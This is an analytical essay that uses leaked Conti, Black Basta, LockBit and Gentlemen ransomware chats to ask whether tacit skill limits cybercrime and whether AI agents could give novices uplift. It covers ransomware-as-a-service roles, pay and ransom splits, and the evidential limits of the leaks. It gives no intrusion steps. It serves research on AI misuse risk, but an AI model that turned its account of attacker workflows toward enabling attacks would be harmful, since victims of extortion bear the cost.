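# What leaked ransomware group chats reveal about tacit skill as a barrier to cybercrime

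## Ransomware work, tacit skill and the claim about AI

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the decryption key. Many groups also copy the victim's data and threaten to publish it. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than $600 million in ransom payments for 2021.

A ransomware attack takes skill, or at least access to someone else's. AI developers and governments now face the practical questions of how much skill is needed, what kind, and whether AI can substitute for it. Internal chats leaked from the ransomware groups Conti (in 2022), Black Basta (2025) and The Gentlemen (2026) offer an unusual view of people doing this work.

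### How ransomware-as-a-service divides the work

In ransomware-as-a-service, core operators supply ransomware and support, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) dates the first reports of this arrangement to 2016 and its widespread use to 2019.

Core operators build and maintain the ransomware, keep the servers running, recruit, and manage the website where they post the data of victims who refuse to pay. This is mostly salaried office work. Gray and colleagues found a message in which a Conti manager, who ran only one part of the organisation, listed his teams and their monthly wages. The teams had about 80 people and wages totalling $146,294 a month, and they included small groups for research and for reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works).

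Affiliates break into an organisation's network, spread through it, take data and run the ransomware. Some buy their initial entry from an access broker, who sells access to organisations that are already compromised. Usually the affiliate also negotiates with the victim, through a web panel that comes with the ransomware, while the core operators control the processing of the payment. Victims who consider paying tend to hire a negotiation company, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024). These arrangements vary, and Conti, for example, had a ransomware negotiator among its own managers.

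Bitcoin's public record shows how some ransoms were divided. Gray and colleagues confirmed 32 Conti payment addresses, and at 17 of them the money went directly to two wallets, split by an exact percentage. Conti's cut ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%, so an affiliate on the most common terms kept $800,000 of a $1 million ransom. Affiliates may get the larger share because skill at intrusion is scarcer than software, but they also bear their own costs and risks, and 17 addresses is a small sample. *Showing the Receipts* describes affiliates moving freely between groups, partly in search of better commission, which gives them some bargaining power.

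The arrangement had already lowered the skill an attacker needs, well before people worried about AI. *A Tale of Two Markets* credits it with giving lower-skilled affiliates techniques that only highly skilled criminals used to have, and with sparing them the expense of developing ransomware. *Inside LockBit* (2025), which examines another large group, describes affiliates who work from manuals or under the core developers' guidance. Researchers disagree about how much technical skill matters in cybercrime, but Conti still valued some technical skill enough to advertise openly for experienced network intruders on a criminal forum in late 2021.

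### Tacit skill and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is whatever people have set down in manuals, software or messages that others can copy. Tacit skill is know-how that people gain by practice or from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Dennis quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* as saying that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

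Polanyi's idea lumps together things that behave very differently when someone tries to write them down. The sociologist Harry Collins separated them. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge has stayed unwritten "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear (Collins calls this "mismatched saliences"). People can write it down, a bit at a time.
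- **Somatic** tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could spell it out in principle, even though the rider cannot.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge is a sense of what a community counts as right or good enough. His example is a master baker's judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable. Collins sees no way to write this kind down by building on what anyone knows today.

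Different kinds of tacit skill feel the same to a learner, because the remedy for lacking any of them is to find someone who knows. A chat log in which a newcomer repeatedly asks a senior colleague for help therefore shows that something was unwritten, but not whether it was hard to write down. Once the colleague types out a good answer, part of the tacit skill is written down, and anyone with the log can copy it.

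Collins's early fieldwork gives a harmless example of people failing with correct instructions. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and others set out to build one. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laser was not especially difficult to build, and someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days.

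The laboratory that passed on the design for the electrodes supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group of builders found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but the builders didn't know that precision hardly mattered. Collins estimated that they lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not talking to each other. When a far more detailed article later appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, one American laboratory began by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

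These were professional physicists, so a beginner could expect to do worse. But the missing fact about the banister rail can be stated in one sentence, and a patient adviser who had seen many attempts could have supplied it. Collins later classed much of what the laser builders lacked as relational, and that kind of gap looks like the easiest for an AI system to fill.

A similar problem occurs in software. Peter Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* describes programmers who set out to extend another group's compiler (a program that translates code). They had the full program and its documentation, and they were highly motivated, but in several major cases they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The original group saw the problems instantly and could suggest simple fixes. This is a harder case than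 the laser because the relevant knowledge was already written down.

### The argument from weapons programmes

The idea that a lack of know-how could hold back dangerous people comes largely from research on weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. The physics would survive in textbooks, but people would have to reinvent much of the craft.

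Their evidence is historical. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plans for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos allowed for a few dozen people, because physicists thought the remaining work was simple. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Soviet designers then set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from a spy. It took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken.

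That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviets also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that war had devastated. Dennis gives a somewhat cleaner example. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two tests still failed, though they were trying unfamiliar designs. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi likewise allowed that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

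Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biology. *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), her study of past programmes, found that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her later book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and attributes much of the difficulty to living organisms, which are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. She does not expect AI to change this. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), she thinks new tools demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that people have warned of "de-skilling" with each new biotechnology since the 1980s.

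More recent experiments are evidence against that view, at least for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models often performed at expert level or above. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that these novices were on average 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

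Ransomware work is entirely digital, which weakens the analogy with weapons. It takes very little manual skill, so Collins's somatic knowledge is mostly irrelevant. Software can also be copied perfectly, and a copied program carries some of its author's skill. Dennis describes something similar in biology. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine, though their staff still need training to use it.

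Failure is also less of a setback in ransomware work than in a weapons programme, which can lose years when something goes wrong. Some ransomware affiliates, according to *A Tale of Two Markets*, scan the entire internet and attack whatever victims they can, so they lose little when one attempt fails, although a clumsy move inside a network may alert the victim. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite observe that training people is also much easier and cheaper for cyber operations than for conventional, nuclear or biological warfare, and that those who cannot train their own people can buy goods and services on grey and black markets.

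Perkovich and Levite think dependable cyber weapons are hard to make, but they explicitly distinguish these from criminal tools. Two cases from Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* show the difference. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges that reporting attributes to the United States and Israel, required nuclear specialists and a replica of the plant for rehearsal. The criminals who attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 reached its billing system but never got to the systems that ran the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself. An extortionist only needs to cause enough trouble to make paying look attractive, which is much easier than precise sabotage.

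So the weapons literature probably overstates the barrier facing a ransomware affiliate. But defenders can raise that barrier by changing their systems, since a manual that was right last year may be wrong today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will harden targets enough to cancel out the help it gives low-skill attackers.

### Learn it, buy it or automate it

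A person who lacks a skill that an attack requires can learn it, buy it or automate it. Learning takes time and often a willing teacher. Buying can mean anything from joining a ransomware service to paying an access broker. It takes money, and presumably also contacts and enough understanding to notice when a seller is cheating.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that hacking tools that people with very little technical knowledge can use existed before AI agents. But an ordinary tool covers only the situations its author foresaw, and when it failed, a novice used to need a colleague to work out why. An AI agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, can in principle look at the failure and try something else, so it might replace the colleague as well as the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)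 already credits general-purpose AI with supplying "some kinds" of tacit knowledge in laboratory biology.

Whether an agent really helps someone depends on what that person could have done without it. Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of success from using AI, compared with the best help otherwise available:

*uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best other help)*

The measured uplift depends mostly on the second term, the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares AI with publicly available research and tools such as web search and community forums. For ransomware that baseline is too low, because it should also include the services for sale. In an invented example, a novice completes an attack 2 times in 100 with a search engine,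 20 times with a rented ransomware kit and its support staff, and 25 times with an AI agent. The agent's uplift is 23 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the kit.

What counts as success also matters, because a good answer about an attack falls short of a completed attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a similar distinction between help with knowledge, such as drafting a plan, and help with carrying out the work, and notes that researchers have seldom tested the second in public.

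The claim to be judged is that AI agents make automation work for people who could neither learn the skills nor buy them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) comes close to making this claim when it predicts that attackers will delegate control of an attack to an AI system and that people without sophisticated technical knowledge will join the pool of attackers. The paper also predicts that each additional attack will become cheaper. Only the prediction about who can attack concerns a skill barrier, meaning a lack of skill that stops someone from completing an attack given the help they can already find or buy. If an experienced crew used AI to attack ten times as many companies, the harm would be serious, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI helps novices.

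Public discussion tends to confuse the two. An October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, is about how often AI plays some part in attacks. That share could be high even if every attacker had been competent before using AI. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expects AI to make attacks more dangerous and more profitable within a year. That forecast could also come true if every attacker had already been competent.

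The most direct evidence against the claim comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, an analysis of large datasets from the criminal underground. It found no wide use of AI to get past the skill barrier in coding for cybercrime, where people already rely on old, ready-made scripts. Vibe coding, or having an AI write software from a plain description, had spread widely, but only already skilled people used it effectively. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests a reason from another field: people with some training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. However, the paper on the underground came out in March 2026 and mostly describes people using AI to help them write code. An agent that runs the attack and checks its own work would require less skill from its user.

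## Judging what the leaked chats can prove

Four large leaks from ransomware groups have become public since 2022, from Conti, Black Basta, LockBit and The Gentlemen. Someone with a grudge or someone who had broken in chose what to release, rather than a researcher designing a sample. Each leak leaves out people and periods that matter for studying skill.

### Where the leaks came from

Conti's chats were leaked because of the war in Ukraine. Cardiet (2026) reports in *From Conti to The Gentlemen* that the group's leaders publicly backed the Russian government on 25 February 2022, and that two days later an anonymous Twitter account began posting their internal messages. Gray and colleagues attribute the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) describe the leaker as an apparent insider in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication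 Network*. Both could be right, since Cardiet reports that most analysts suspect a researcher who already had access to Conti's systems.

An account called ExploitWhispers released Black Basta's chats in February 2025 because, it said, the group had attacked Russian banks. In *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*, published by Communications of the ACM, Jeremy Kirk of the security company Intel 471 says his analysts could not substantiate those attacks. Nobody knows how the leaker got in, though a researcher at SpyCloud thinks the vengeful tone suggests someone already in the chat. A leaker with a grudge might withhold messages that contradict their story, so something's absence from the logs proves little.

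In May 2025 an unknown intruder defaced LockBit's website and posted the database behind its affiliate panel. The leaked conversations are between affiliates and victims, not between colleagues, so they reveal little about how attackers learned their work. The leak is more useful for seeing how far affiliates got. The data also comes from a few months when LockBit was rebuilding after a British police operation, so it is a poor guide to the group at its height.

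Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), by a team of volunteer and company researchers, traces the leak of the group's chats to a break-in at 4VPS, a Russian hosting provider that the group used. A seller asked $10,000 for the data on 5 May 2026 and gave it away three days later.

| Leak | Period covered | Contents | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti, Jabber server | 21 June 2020 to 25 February 2022 | 168,624 messages, 463 aliases | Gray and colleagues |
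| Conti, Rocket.Chat server | 31 August 2020 to 26 February 2022 | 88,110 messages, 248 aliases | Gray and colleagues |
| Black Basta | 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024 | 196,045 messages | Cardiet |
| LockBit panel | 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 | Database with 75 affiliates and 103 victims | Cardiet |
| The Gentlemen | 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026 | 3,366 messages, 22 rooms, 9 usernames | Ransom-ISAC |

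(Jabber and Rocket.Chat are ordinary messaging systems that anyone can run on their own server.)

The Gentlemen leak is much smaller than the others, and the group's administrator, who calls himself zeta88, wrote about half of it. It covers roughly six months of an operation that had been running for at least ten months. Ransom-ISAC could confirm 66 victims from the chats, about 16% of the more than 400 the group has publicly claimed, and therefore treats all its counts as lower bounds.

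### Why published counts differ

Most of the disagreements over size have ordinary explanations. Cornell and colleagues count 168,740 Jabber messages from Conti, 116 more than Gray and colleagues, in a translated copy that covers five more days. They also count 450 user IDs where Gray and colleagues count 463, presumably because the two teams cleaned up the names differently. Neither ID count gives the number of people, because one person may use several names.

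Cardiet puts the Conti leak at "200,000+" messages in one place and "roughly 60,000" in another. The larger number fits Jabber and Rocket.Chat combined. The smaller number may cover only the later of the two Jabber files, since Cornell and colleagues' daily averages imply about 60,800 Jabber messages after a gap in the records in the winter of 2020–21. However, Cardiet applies the smaller number to the whole period.

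Ransom-ISAC found 3,366 messages in The Gentlemen's leaked chats by counting each message ID once. Its monthly figures and its per-member figures each add up to 3,733, so they probably include duplicates. A text search would miss 273 of the 3,366 messages because they contain only an image. webhosting.today's *A ransomware group's backend was leaked because their hosting provider got hacked* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point had about 8,200 "lines" of chat, but a message with line breaks takes up several lines in a file. Another company, Gurucul, counts 23 chat rooms, while Ransom-ISAC counts 22. Ransom-ISAC's picture of the download shows 22 room folders and one zip file, so Gurucul may have counted the zip file as a room.

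The published accounts conflict more seriously over which channels leaked. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes conversations from the channels INFO, general, TOOLS and PODBOR (Russian for "selection"). Ransom-ISAC lists the same four channels as missing from the export, though members mention them. INFO matters most here because Ransom-ISAC describes it as the group's knowledge base. Without it, a reader sees members asking each other for help but not the notes they could have looked up, so the group seems to depend more on personal teaching than it did.

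I think the likeliest explanation is that both teams had much the same messages and labelled them differently.

Check Point and Ransom-ISAC name the same nine accounts, and a general channel open to every affiliate would probably have added more names. Check Point places one member's recommendation of an AI model in INFO, while Ransom-ISAC logs it in a room with only two participants. Ransom-ISAC's labels are also inconsistent, since it assigns one message to PODBOR that it elsewhere places in an exported room. But Check Point had 44.4 MB of a collection that the seller showed as about 16 GB, and it may have received a different portion. Comparing message IDs would settle the matter. Until then, it is safer to assume that the knowledge base is missing.

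### Whether the chats are genuine

The best checks rely on details that a forger could not easily have written. Gray and colleagues looked up the Bitcoin addresses in the Conti chats and found that they fitted what was already known about the group's payments. Some had received money from addresses that victims had paid. The researchers also found no contradictions within the chats and note that gaps in the logs coincide with times when law enforcement had disrupted the group.

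Ransom-ISAC made a similar check on The Gentlemen. In February 2026 zeta88 posted a link to a payment for a colleague, who confirmed receiving it, and the public Bitcoin record shows a transfer of about $1,400. The Black Basta chats can be checked the same way, since Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder* quotes an analyst at the blockchain company Chainalysis who used payment data in them to study the services the group relied on.

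The Gentlemen also admitted the breach, confirming that part of the chat server was compromised and that a leaked password was real. That admission is embarrassing for a group recruiting affiliates. Their claim that the intruder never reached the important systems is self-serving and deserves less weight. LevelBlue's *A Closer Look at The Gentlemen's Alleged Leak* concludes that the data's source and authenticity cannot be verified, but LevelBlue was judging from the sale posts and samples. The payment and the admission together make a wholesale forgery very unlikely.

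None of this would catch a few deleted or altered messages among thousands of real ones. Genuine messages can also contain false claims. ExploitWhispers accused Black Basta members of taking ransoms without supplying working decryption tools, and the chats do mention problems with encryption. But Halit Alptekin of the security company PRODAFT warned that people in an internal conflict may use such problems as leverage.

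### How researchers coded the texts

Gray and colleagues mainly wanted to trace payments. They searched the Conti chats for Bitcoin addresses, read the ten messages before and after each one, and labelled the address by its purpose, such as salary, reimbursement or ransom payment. They used machine translation for most of the Russian and had help with the rest from a native speaker who knew the criminal slang.

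One person labelled each address, so the team tested whether different people would have chosen the same labels. Three raters independently labelled 100 posts, and their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.73 means that the raters agreed about 84% of the time. That is a respectable score, but it applies to posts containing cryptocurrency addresses. Deciding whether a message requests wages is much easier than deciding whether its author is a competent intruder, so the score doesn't support judgements of competence.

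The team assigned roles separately. They read the whole Jabber set, ranked the 463 aliases by how connected they were, and concentrated on the top 50, or about 11%. When a role was unclear, they inferred it from the discussion and the people that person worked with. This is a sensible way to study management, but it leaves the people at the bottom mostly undescribed.

Specialists have drawn conflicting conclusions from the Gentlemen leak about someone called hastalamuerte, whom the chats often mention. Check Point thinks this is another name for zeta88, who runs the group, partly because zeta88's messages often look copied or adapted from hastalamuerte's. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) takes hastalamuerte to be an access broker, because other members wait for him to supply targets. Since specialists disagree about whether he runs the group or sells to it, fine distinctions between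 members' skill levels based on these chats deserve little trust.

### Conti was not one stable organisation

Most early studies of Conti pooled all twenty months of messages. Cornell and colleagues tested whether that was reasonable. They first grouped messages that one person sent to another less than an hour apart into a single conversation, so that people who type in short bursts would not look unusually important. They then split the period into 14-day windows and recorded who contacted whom, and how often, in each.

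Comparing two windows gives a correlation. A value of 1 would mean the same pattern of contacts, and a value near 0 would mean that knowing one pattern is almost no help in predicting the other. The researchers found four periods, which they call regimes:

| Regime | Dates | Messages per day | Active IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 June to 18 September 2020 | 789 | 263 |
| II | 18 September to 16 November 2020 | 641 | 172 |
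| III | 29 January to 1 December 2021 | 162 | 320 |
| IV | 1 December 2021 to 2 March 2022 | 122 | 148 |

Pairs of windows from the same regime had an average correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.085 for pairs from different regimes. Some of that difference was inevitable, because the researchers used these same correlations to draw the regime boundaries, and windows in the same regime also tend to be closer in time. But 0.085 is itself very low, so learning from the 2020 messages whom recruits turned to for help would be little use in predicting whom they turned to a year later.

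Judging by the daily averages, nearly two-thirds of the Jabber messages date from the first five months, so a researcher who picks messages at random, or collects the most vivid quotations, will mostly be describing Conti in 2020.

The leak contains no records from 16 November 2020 to 29 January 2021, between regimes II and III. The group may still have been active then. If Gray and colleagues are right that gaps coincide with police disruption, the leak is missing a time when members probably had to improvise, which is when differences in skill would have been easiest to see.

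The end of the record is thin for another reason. Some of the later conversation probably took place on a new server that is not in the leak. Within four minutes on 22 October 2021, one member sent 139 copies of instructions for moving to that server. Many people went quiet on the old server afterwards, though some busy members stayed for a good while.

### The people who are missing

Cornell and colleagues also looked at how quickly an observer would come across each participant. The busiest quarter of IDs turned up early in any stretch of messages, while new IDs from the rest kept appearing throughout each regime.

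Participants who write infrequently take longer to notice, so the researchers shuffled the order of the conversations while keeping who had spoken to whom. New names stopped appearing sooner in the shuffled version. This means many of the quieter participants arrived late and were active only briefly, rather than writing occasionally over the whole period. Anyone who sees only part of the record will therefore miss many of them.

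The paper does not call these people novices, and some will have been outside suppliers or busy members using second accounts. But a recruit who tried the work for a fortnight and gave up would look the same in the chats. Many of Conti's least skilled members are probably in this group, which a study of the top 50 aliases leaves out.

The evidence from The Gentlemen is more direct. In January 2026 zeta88 said that an older chat server was still running and had newcomers on it. That server is not in the leak, so the chats where beginners would most likely appear are missing. Another member, Kunder, mentioned "my people" working on tools, but they have no usernames in the chats. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis (Part 2)* (2026), which covers a later batch of files, lists a dozen accounts added to the group's storage server between January and March 2026, compared with nine usernames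 in the chats. Some of those accounts may be shared or duplicates, but the group probably had more than nine people.

### Reading a message as evidence of skill

A sensible reader first works out who wrote a message, when, and to whom, and then what kind of message it is. The four kinds below run from the strongest evidence of whether someone had a skill to the weakest.

| Kind of message | What it supports | How it can mislead |
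|---|---|---|
| Observed act, such as a pasted result or a traceable payment | The person did this at least once, with whatever help they had | A colleague or a bought tool may have done the hard part |
| Instruction | The writer could put this into words and thought the reader needed it | The writer may have copied it without ever having done it |
| Complaint | Something went wrong, or the writer thought so | The writer may blame the wrong cause or be pursuing a quarrel |
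| Boast | The writer wanted others to believe it | It may be entirely untrue |

One conversation between zeta88 and Kunder contains both the strongest and the weakest kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the $1,400 payment, which is solid evidence that money moved but doesn't show whether either man could break into a network. In the same exchange, zeta88 boasted about how much money he had cashed out over his life. Ransom-ISAC reads the figure as about 800 bitcoin and warns that he may well be bragging, while Check Point reads the same remark as about 800 transactions. The boast is therefore doubtful, and its meaning is unclear.

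When the question is about failure, though, a complaint is stronger evidence than an instruction, especially if the writer is admitting their own mistake and gains nothing by doing so.

The messages that follow a request for help are often more informative than the request itself. If a senior colleague answers a newcomer in one sentence and the newcomer reports that it worked, the missing knowledge was easy to write down, as it was for Collins's laser builders. If the newcomer still can't do the task after three explanations, the missing knowledge was probably harder to convey. If the colleague takes over the task, the chat can't show whether the knowledge was hard to convey, because experts also take over when they are busy or impatient.

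It also helps to count separate people and incidents rather than messages. Twenty messages about one broken program describe a single failure, and one talkative member can make a rare problem look common.

### What people did not need to type

Tacit skill is hard to find in a chat log because people write when they need something or when something has gone wrong. An experienced intruder who notices that a network looks odd and changes course may never mention it, and might struggle to explain it if asked. The logs therefore probably overrepresent knowledge that is easy to write down, relative to this kind of judgement. Even if an AI system can answer most of the questions in the chats, that doesn't show it can supply the judgement.

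Where people worked also affects what they typed. Cardiet reports that Black Basta operated from two offices in Moscow, where a beginner could watch a colleague's screen or ask for help in person. The Gentlemen seem to have been spread over several time zones, so more of their teaching may have gone through the chat. More requests for help in their logs would therefore not necessarily mean that they were less skilled. The Conti data that Gray and colleagues used had no images, so it would also leave out any instructions given through screenshots, which are a natural way to show someone what to do.

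### Leaks come from groups that succeeded

All four groups were large or prolific enough for a leak to attract attention. Conti ranked among the top three ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021, and The Gentlemen were second in early 2026. No comparable archive exists for people who bought a ransomware kit, failed to make it work and gave up.

Researchers could be wrong to infer that a skill was necessary just because the leaked groups had it. In an invented case, 100 crews start out, 80 with an experienced network intruder and 20 without. One in ten succeeds in each set, and only the successful crews' chats leak. Eight of the ten leaked archives will feature an experienced intruder, so the skill will look essential even though it made no difference. To measure a skill barrier, a researcher would also need records from the 90 crews that failed.

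The four leaks are also not independent cases. Cardiet argues that one negotiator, known as Tinker, worked for Conti, then Black Basta, then The Gentlemen. The move to The Gentlemen is less certain than the first move, because Tinker is not among the nine usernames in the Gentlemen chats, and Ransom-ISAC describes the older messages linking Black Basta and The Gentlemen as screenshots from 2023. But KELA found that members of The Gentlemen had studied Black Basta's leaked chats to improve their methods. A habit that appears in both groups may have spread by copying, so its second appearance is weak evidence that every successful group needs it.

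Selection bias is much less of a problem for the opposite kind of claim, that attackers can succeed without having a particular skill themselves. One successful crew that lacked the skill and bought it from someone else is enough to show this, however unusual the crew was.

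## Identifying the skills the groups depended on

A reader has to infer the skills an attack required from the jobs people held, what they earned, whom they wrote to and whom they asked for help, because nobody in the leaked chats listed them. All of these clues can mislead. For example, people's pay depends partly on what they could earn elsewhere, and a person who writes to everybody may only be handing out wages.

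### The kinds of work

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) labelled most of the active members of Conti's Jabber server by occupation. The table lists these labels beside the roles that Check Point Research later described in The Gentlemen.

| Work | At Conti | In The Gentlemen |
|---|---|---|
| Software upkeep | Programmers, reverse engineers, and staff who disguised the software from security products | zeta88 |
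| Testing | Staff who checked whether security products would notice the software | No separate role listed |
| Intrusion | Attack teams, some of them working in offices, and affiliates | qbit, quant and other affiliates, sometimes zeta88 |
| Victim research | Researchers who looked up a company's business and revenue | No separate role listed, though zeta88 chose targets |
| Negotiation | Staff who dealt with victims and earned commission | zeta88 |
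| Administration | System administrators and recruiters | zeta88 |
| Management | The overall boss, stern, and several team managers | zeta88 |

Much of Conti's work would be familiar in any software company. One programmer, who had probably written the server side of another program the group relied on, apparently didn't know what his software was for. His manager told him it analysed advertising. The group needed his skill, but he could have learned it in a legal job.

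The work of intruders and negotiators was less predictable because each victim was different. Negotiators needed a demand that was lucrative but realistic, so the groups' researchers first studied what the victim earned. In one leaked negotiation, The Gentlemen first demanded $250,000 and received $190,000.

In *Relationships Matter*, a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Manatova and Camp split Conti's operation into eight stages, from keeping the servers running to restoring a paying victim's files, and listed the roles involved in each. IT administrators appear in five stages, more than any other role. Conti clearly couldn't operate without them, but it might have replaced any one of them quite easily.

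### One manager's monthly budget

Gray and colleagues found the wage list of a manager called mango, who oversaw development and infrastructure. Dividing each team's wages by its headcount gives its average monthly pay.

| Team | People | Monthly wages | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
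| Open-source intelligence (research from public information) | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| All | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Mango noted that one of the three people on the new team had not started yet. If that person was not paid, the other two averaged $2,000, which moves the team from last place to third.

Reverse engineering is a demanding technical specialism, yet Conti's reverse engineers earned on average 22% less than the main team and 35% less than the people who looked things up in public sources. They may have been juniors, or Conti may have found plenty of candidates. An employer only has to pay enough to keep a worker, which can be far less than it would lose if the worker left.

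Averages also don't show what each person earned. If two members of the main team had earned $10,000 each and the other 50 had averaged about $1,549, mango's line for the team would be the same.

Differences like this seem to have existed. Gray and colleagues added up the money received at Bitcoin addresses that particular members seemed to claim as their own. A developer called baget had received about $400,000, or $20,000 a month over the twenty months of the leak, which is more than ten times the main team's average. The totals are rough and may include money that wasn't wages. Mango's $470,000, for example, could include pay that he passed on to his staff.

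The bigger problem is that mango's list probably leaves out most of the people who broke into networks. Another manager, target, ran the attack teams and handled their office budgets. Addresses that Gray and colleagues labelled as salary addresses received $21.9 million, whereas twenty months of mango's budget would come to about $2.9 million. Even if some of the larger sum was not for salaries, mango's teams were probably a small part of the payroll.

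People who shared in the ransoms could earn much more. Negotiation staff received 0.5% to 1% of each payment, or $5,000 to $10,000 from a $1 million ransom. The upper figure is more than five months' average pay in the main team. Affiliates usually received 80%, though part of that made up for attacks that earned nothing.

Working hours may be a better clue to scarcity than wages. According to Check Point Research, members of Conti's attack teams were constantly on call and celebrated when they got a free weekend. Managers expected them to be ready to work even over New Year, when other employees were effectively on paid holiday, because an absent colleague could give defenders time to stop a break-in. Their skill was hard to replace at short notice, either because Conti had few spare intruders or because only the person who had started a break-in could easily finish it.

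### What people wrote about

In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) looked at the vocabulary of the Jabber chats. They gathered each person's messages into one document, removed repeated copies of group announcements, and dropped anyone with fewer than 100 useful words, which left 137 of the 346 people.

They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. It treats each such set of words as a topic, and each person's messages as a mixture of topics:

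*P(word | person) = sum over topics of P(word | topic) × P(topic | person)*

For instance, if "salary" makes up 5% of the words in a management topic and 0.1% in a technical one, someone whose messages are 60% management and 40% technical should use it about 3% of the time. The computer works backwards from the word counts to estimate the mixtures. The researchers named the topics themselves after reading the most typical words and messages. They settled on five topics, which they called business, technical, internal tasking and management, malware, and customer service and problem-solving.

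On average, 44% of a person's messages fell under the two non-technical topics (business and management), 32% under the technical and malware topics, and 24% under customer service and problem-solving. Only six of the 137 people, about 4%, devoted more than 95% of their messages to one topic. Ruellan and colleagues call the rest all-rounders and conclude that a large ransomware operation needs a workforce with more than technical skills.

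The conclusion is sensible, but the 4% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. A coder whose messages were 88% technical counts as an all-rounder, as does a manager with 85% of his messages on malware. The averages also give equal weight to someone with 101 useful words and someone with 55,817.

The choice of server also skews the result towards office talk. Members used Jabber to ask for their wages, while the office-based attack teams talked on Rocket.Chat, which the study left out. The non-technical label isn't always reliable either. Customer service and problem-solving counts as non-technical, but its sample message explains why a piece of software crashes and what its users should send it. Some of the most useful expert help may therefore fall outside the 32%.

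Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion from the same chats in *Inside the leak* (2025). They mapped who wrote to whom, read messages to work out people's roles, and compared those roles with positions in the network. They found a hierarchy with defined leadership and task specialisation. Whelan, Jones, Martin and Bright also combined network and content analysis in *The internal structure of ransomware criminal groups* (2025), which examines Conti's units, functions and roles. Cornell and colleagues group it with studies that mostly treat the twenty months as a single period.

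The two findings are compatible, because a reverse engineer can have a narrow job and still write about wages, broken servers and holidays. A member's job is a better guide to their skill than the topics they discuss, since talking about a subject takes much less knowledge than doing the work.

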